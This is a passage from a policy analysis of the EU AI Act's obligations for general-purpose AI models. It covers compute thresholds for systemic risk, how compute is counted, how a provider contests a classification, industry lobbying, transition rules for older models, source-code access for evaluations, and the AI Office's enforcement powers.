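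The rules seem to apply to a company that significantly changes a pre-August 2025 model after that date, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), but the firm expects difficulties in practice.

The AI Office has since published a longer set of answers to companies' questions. According to CADE's short news summary, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the obligations of a company that modifies a model depend on both the level of modification and the company's operational control over the resulting system. This suggests that the AI Office considers more than compute, as it already does with control of the weights.

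It is also unclear who is responsible for a modification that is too small to make the modifier a provider. Orrick infers that the original developer remains responsible, even for changes it did not make, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark and so becomes the provider. That exception would affect many companies that sell adapted models under their own brand, and it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that only a significant change makes a modifier a provider.

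The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original developer what they have changed. Orrick therefore recommends that developers' contracts require modifiers to report changes, allow audits and reimburse any fines they cause. Such terms are practical in commercial licences but awkward for open models, because a developer that restricts modification too tightly could lose the open-source exemption.

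## Systemic-risk models and models already on the market

The provider's duties for most general-purpose models are largely paperwork. The extra duties for systemic-risk models are much heavier, so the test for this category matters a great deal to the largest developers.

### How a model is classified

Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model creates only a presumption that it has them, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute.

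Providers have two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model passes the threshold, or after they learn that it will. In April, the Commission reasoned that providers know this in advance because they reserve chips before a training run. It expected them to estimate the compute for the main pre-training run before starting it, and to notify if the estimate exceeded the threshold. In July, it asked them to estimate the total training compute instead, including later stages.

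This affects models near the threshold. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 200 billion active parameters on 8 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

If the developer also plans to use 10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning, the total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the April draft, it could have started the main run without notifying anyone, as long as it monitored its compute. Under the final guidelines, it must make the full estimate before the run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks.

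The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain the method. Since the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, the second digit will often mean little. The early warning is more useful, because the AI Office wants informal contact with developers while they are still training.

### What counts towards the threshold

The European Commission measures compute more broadly for the 10^25 threshold than for the 10^23 one. For the higher threshold, developers must count almost all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, not only the operations that update its parameters. The table compares the treatment of four doubtful items.

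| Compute used to | April draft | Final guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generate private synthetic data | Counted, by estimate if necessary | Counted, including discarded samples |
| Generate publicly accessible synthetic data | Counted | Not counted |
| Train a model that the new one imitates (distillation) | Not addressed | Not counted |
| Train reward models, which score outputs during training | Not addressed | Not counted |

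Synthetic data can make a large difference. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion active parameters to write 10 trillion tokens of text and keeps the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer then trains a new model with 50 billion parameters on the remaining trillion tokens and nine trillion others. The training takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the Act presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities. If the developer had used a public synthetic dataset made in the same way, the total would have been 3 × 10^24. The Commission makes this exception because developers may not be able to tell public synthetic data from other public data.

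The exception for distillation is harder to defend, because it leaves the compute used to train the larger model out of the smaller model's total, even if the smaller model acquires much of the larger one's ability. The Commission would have to designate such a model individually.

### Contesting a classification

The April draft did not cover how a provider could contest a classification, but the European Commission explained the Act's procedure in the final guidelines. When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The provider has to prove its case with actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools.

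The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. For models trained with slightly more than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, this should become easier as leading developers train more capable models, because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

A provider cannot escape the systemic-risk duties by arguing that its safeguards remove the risk. The Commission counts safeguards as a way of meeting those duties. This is sensible, because fine-tuning can remove many safeguards cheaply.

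A provider's duties continue while it contests a classification, and the guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's decision. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

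The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's reach as well as its abilities, so a widely used model could qualify with less compute. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but only with new reasons, and must wait another six months if the request fails. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model as required, the Commission can designate the model anyway. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model met the test, and the provider risks a fine.

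### Microsoft's request for a higher threshold

In its June paper, DIGITALEUROPE did not ask for a higher threshold or lighter systemic-risk duties, but Microsoft proposed raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a set of demands and answers to the consultation. Microsoft argued that the existing threshold covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended. Its German subsidiary sent the document to the German economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025).

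Microsoft's response does not reliably reflect DIGITALEUROPE's views, although the association listed Microsoft as a member in 2023. For example, Microsoft argued that RAIL licences do not meet the Act's definition of open source, while DIGITALEUROPE wanted them to qualify for the open-source exemption.

Microsoft had a point about the threshold, because by mid-2025 developers had probably trained dozens of models with more than 10^25 FLOP but only a handful with more than 10^26, so the systemic-risk category was no longer limited to the few most advanced models. But Microsoft warned that compute thresholds can overlook "substantial performance gains that can be achieved with relatively less compute". This supports keeping the threshold or even lowering it, since better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute.

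Whether the threshold should rise depends on the purpose of the systemic-risk category. If the category is meant to cover the few leading models at any time, the threshold should rise as those models grow. It should not rise if the category is meant to cover models that could cause great harm, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous after a better one appears. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the first view, while its definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to public health and security, gives some support to the second.

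If the threshold is too low, a provider can contest its classification, at some cost, but if it is too high, nobody has to assess a dangerous model unless the Commission notices and designates it. This seems a good reason to prefer the lower figure, at least while the Commission has little experience of designating models.

The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Microsoft wanted this done before 2 August 2025 if possible, which was unrealistic because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to a delegated act. The consultation closed less than three months before August.

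The final guidelines kept the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the digital omnibus, but a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), lists no change to the threshold.

Microsoft got more of what it wanted on smaller points. The Commission dropped the combined-total rule for modifiers, which Microsoft had opposed partly because it might discourage small safety improvements to models just below the threshold. Microsoft also wanted to leave synthetic data out of the count because developers cannot easily trace which samples enter the final training data. The Commission exempted only public data, but its instruction to count discarded samples makes tracing less necessary.

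### Older models

Under Article 111 of the Act, providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DIGITALEUROPE wanted these models to stay outside most of the rules permanently, unless their developers changed them enough to create a "distinct model". From August 2027, their providers would need only a copyright policy and a training summary.

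The proposal made no exception for systemic-risk models, so a developer could have kept offering an older model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold without ever assessing its risks under Article 55.

DIGITALEUROPE argued that without an exemption, companies might withdraw older models because compliance would cost more than the models were worth, which would hurt customers who had built products on them. This is plausible for a small developer with a little-used model, but less convincing for systemic-risk models, whose developers can usually afford the work. By August 2027 every model concerned will be at least two years old, and developers often retire the models they host sooner than that. The exemption would probably have mattered most for models with downloadable weights, which stay in circulation even if the developer withdraws them.

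The European Commission could not grant a permanent exemption through guidelines, but it made compliance easier. As in the April draft, developers do not have to retrain older models or make them "unlearn" data if this is impossible, or if information about the data is missing or would be disproportionately difficult to find. They must disclose and justify these cases in the copyright policy and the training summary.

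The Commission also specified that the 2027 deadline covers an older model's entire lifecycle, which it now defines to include all later training by the same developer. So a company can apparently keep improving a model from before August 2025 and still have until August 2027 to comply. Until that deadline, the Commission's approach is more generous to developers that keep updating old models than DIGITALEUROPE's proposal, which would have ended the exemption after a large enough update.

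Lawmakers had a chance to adopt the association's proposal in the digital omnibus. They did revise the transitional rules, but Cuatrecasas describes changes only for AI systems:

- If a company lawfully placed at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules applied, it can keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same.
- Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content.

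DIGITALEUROPE had asked for a lasting exemption from the transparency rules for existing systems, so four months was much less than it wanted. The Cuatrecasas summary lists nothing on older general-purpose models, and neither it nor Mayer Brown's lists a rule on modifications, though summaries can leave things out.

The law's stated reasons help explain this. In the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed the unexpectedly heavy burden on late technical standards for high-risk systems and delays in setting up national authorities. Neither problem affected model providers in the same way, as they had the Code of Practice and a single supervisor.

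High-risk systems also seem to have been a bigger concern for DIGITALEUROPE. According to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*, the association estimated that complying with the Act could cost companies about €3.3 billion a year and asked for parts of it to be postponed to allow more discussion of how to define high-risk systems. Lawmakers did postpone the high-risk rules, to December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system.

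### Access to source code

DIGITALEUROPE also asked lawmakers to delete the provisions that let authorities demand source code, including Article 92, which covers evaluations of general-purpose models. It argued that authorities lacked the means to protect the code, that leaks could expose vulnerabilities or help competitors, and that the EU's trade agreement with Japan prohibits forced disclosure.

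The concern about leaks is reasonable, since a leading developer's code is worth stealing. The trade argument is weaker because the agreement covers disclosure between the EU and Japan, so it would not protect the American and Chinese companies that develop most of the largest models.

The association defined source code narrowly as human-readable instructions, excluding training data, logs and weights. Removing the Commission's access to source code would therefore not have stopped it from requesting a model's weights, which are usually more important to an evaluator than the code because they mainly determine the model's behaviour.

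The Commission's rules on evaluations took the opposite approach. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that runs the model. The Commission can ask for at least as much access as the provider's own employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

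The rules partly address DIGITALEUROPE's concern. The Commission must specify what it wants and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Outside experts must keep the information confidential and maintain security protocols, and the Commission must check whether they have had contracts with the provider or its competitors in the previous twelve months. These safeguards cover the experts' security more than the Commission's own.

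### The AI Office's independence and powers

DIGITALEUROPE wanted the AI Office to have independence and wider powers across the EU, especially for the staff who evaluate systemic-risk models. This would have strengthened supervision in some respects. DIGITALEUROPE objected that the same office writes guidance, interprets the rules and imposes penalties, and that it is open to political influence because it is part of the Commission.

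The submission cited the precedent of the UK's AI Safety Institute, which operates separately from regulators. But the institute is part of a government department, so it is not independent of politicians.

DIGITALEUROPE's proposal would have weakened national supervision by removing authorities' power to demand extra measures for AI systems that comply with the Act but still pose a risk. It would also have created an Industry Advisory Council that the independent office would have had to consult. Companies would have dealt with one stronger supervisor instead of many, and would have had a formal way to influence it.

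Lawmakers widened the AI Office's powers without making it independent. Cuatrecasas explains that, under the omnibus, the office alone supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the system and model come from the same company or corporate group. A developer's chatbot and the model behind it therefore usually have the same supervisor. The office also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including biometrics, law enforcement and much of finance.

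For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, make companies' commitments binding and impose fines. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*, still defines the office as a function of the Commission.

### The first year and enforcement

Some companies wanted more than a year between the start of the duties and their enforcement. Microsoft asked for a grace period for developers that signed the Code of Practice, because the code was late. In *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), ten trade bodies, including BSA, complained that the draft code required outside parties to take part in risk assessments and imposed complicated reporting. DIGITALEUROPE did not sign it, but may still have agreed.

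The European Commission kept the duties in force for all providers but offered help to any that expected difficulties, whether or not they had signed the code. It promised particular consideration to companies releasing their first systemic-risk model. It also accepted that outside evaluators were still few and their methods inconsistent, and said it would take this into account in enforcement. Developers already training or planning a systemic-risk model for later release had to notify the Commission by 16 August 2025.

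The Commission focuses on checking whether providers that signed the code follow it, and may reduce their fines in recognition of commitments they have carried out. Other providers must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information and access to their models.

The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. If there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can also take urgent interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Providers have at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary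 findings before it imposes a fine.

Until the 2027 deadline has passed, the Commission presumably cannot fine a provider for failing to meet these duties for models released before August 2025.
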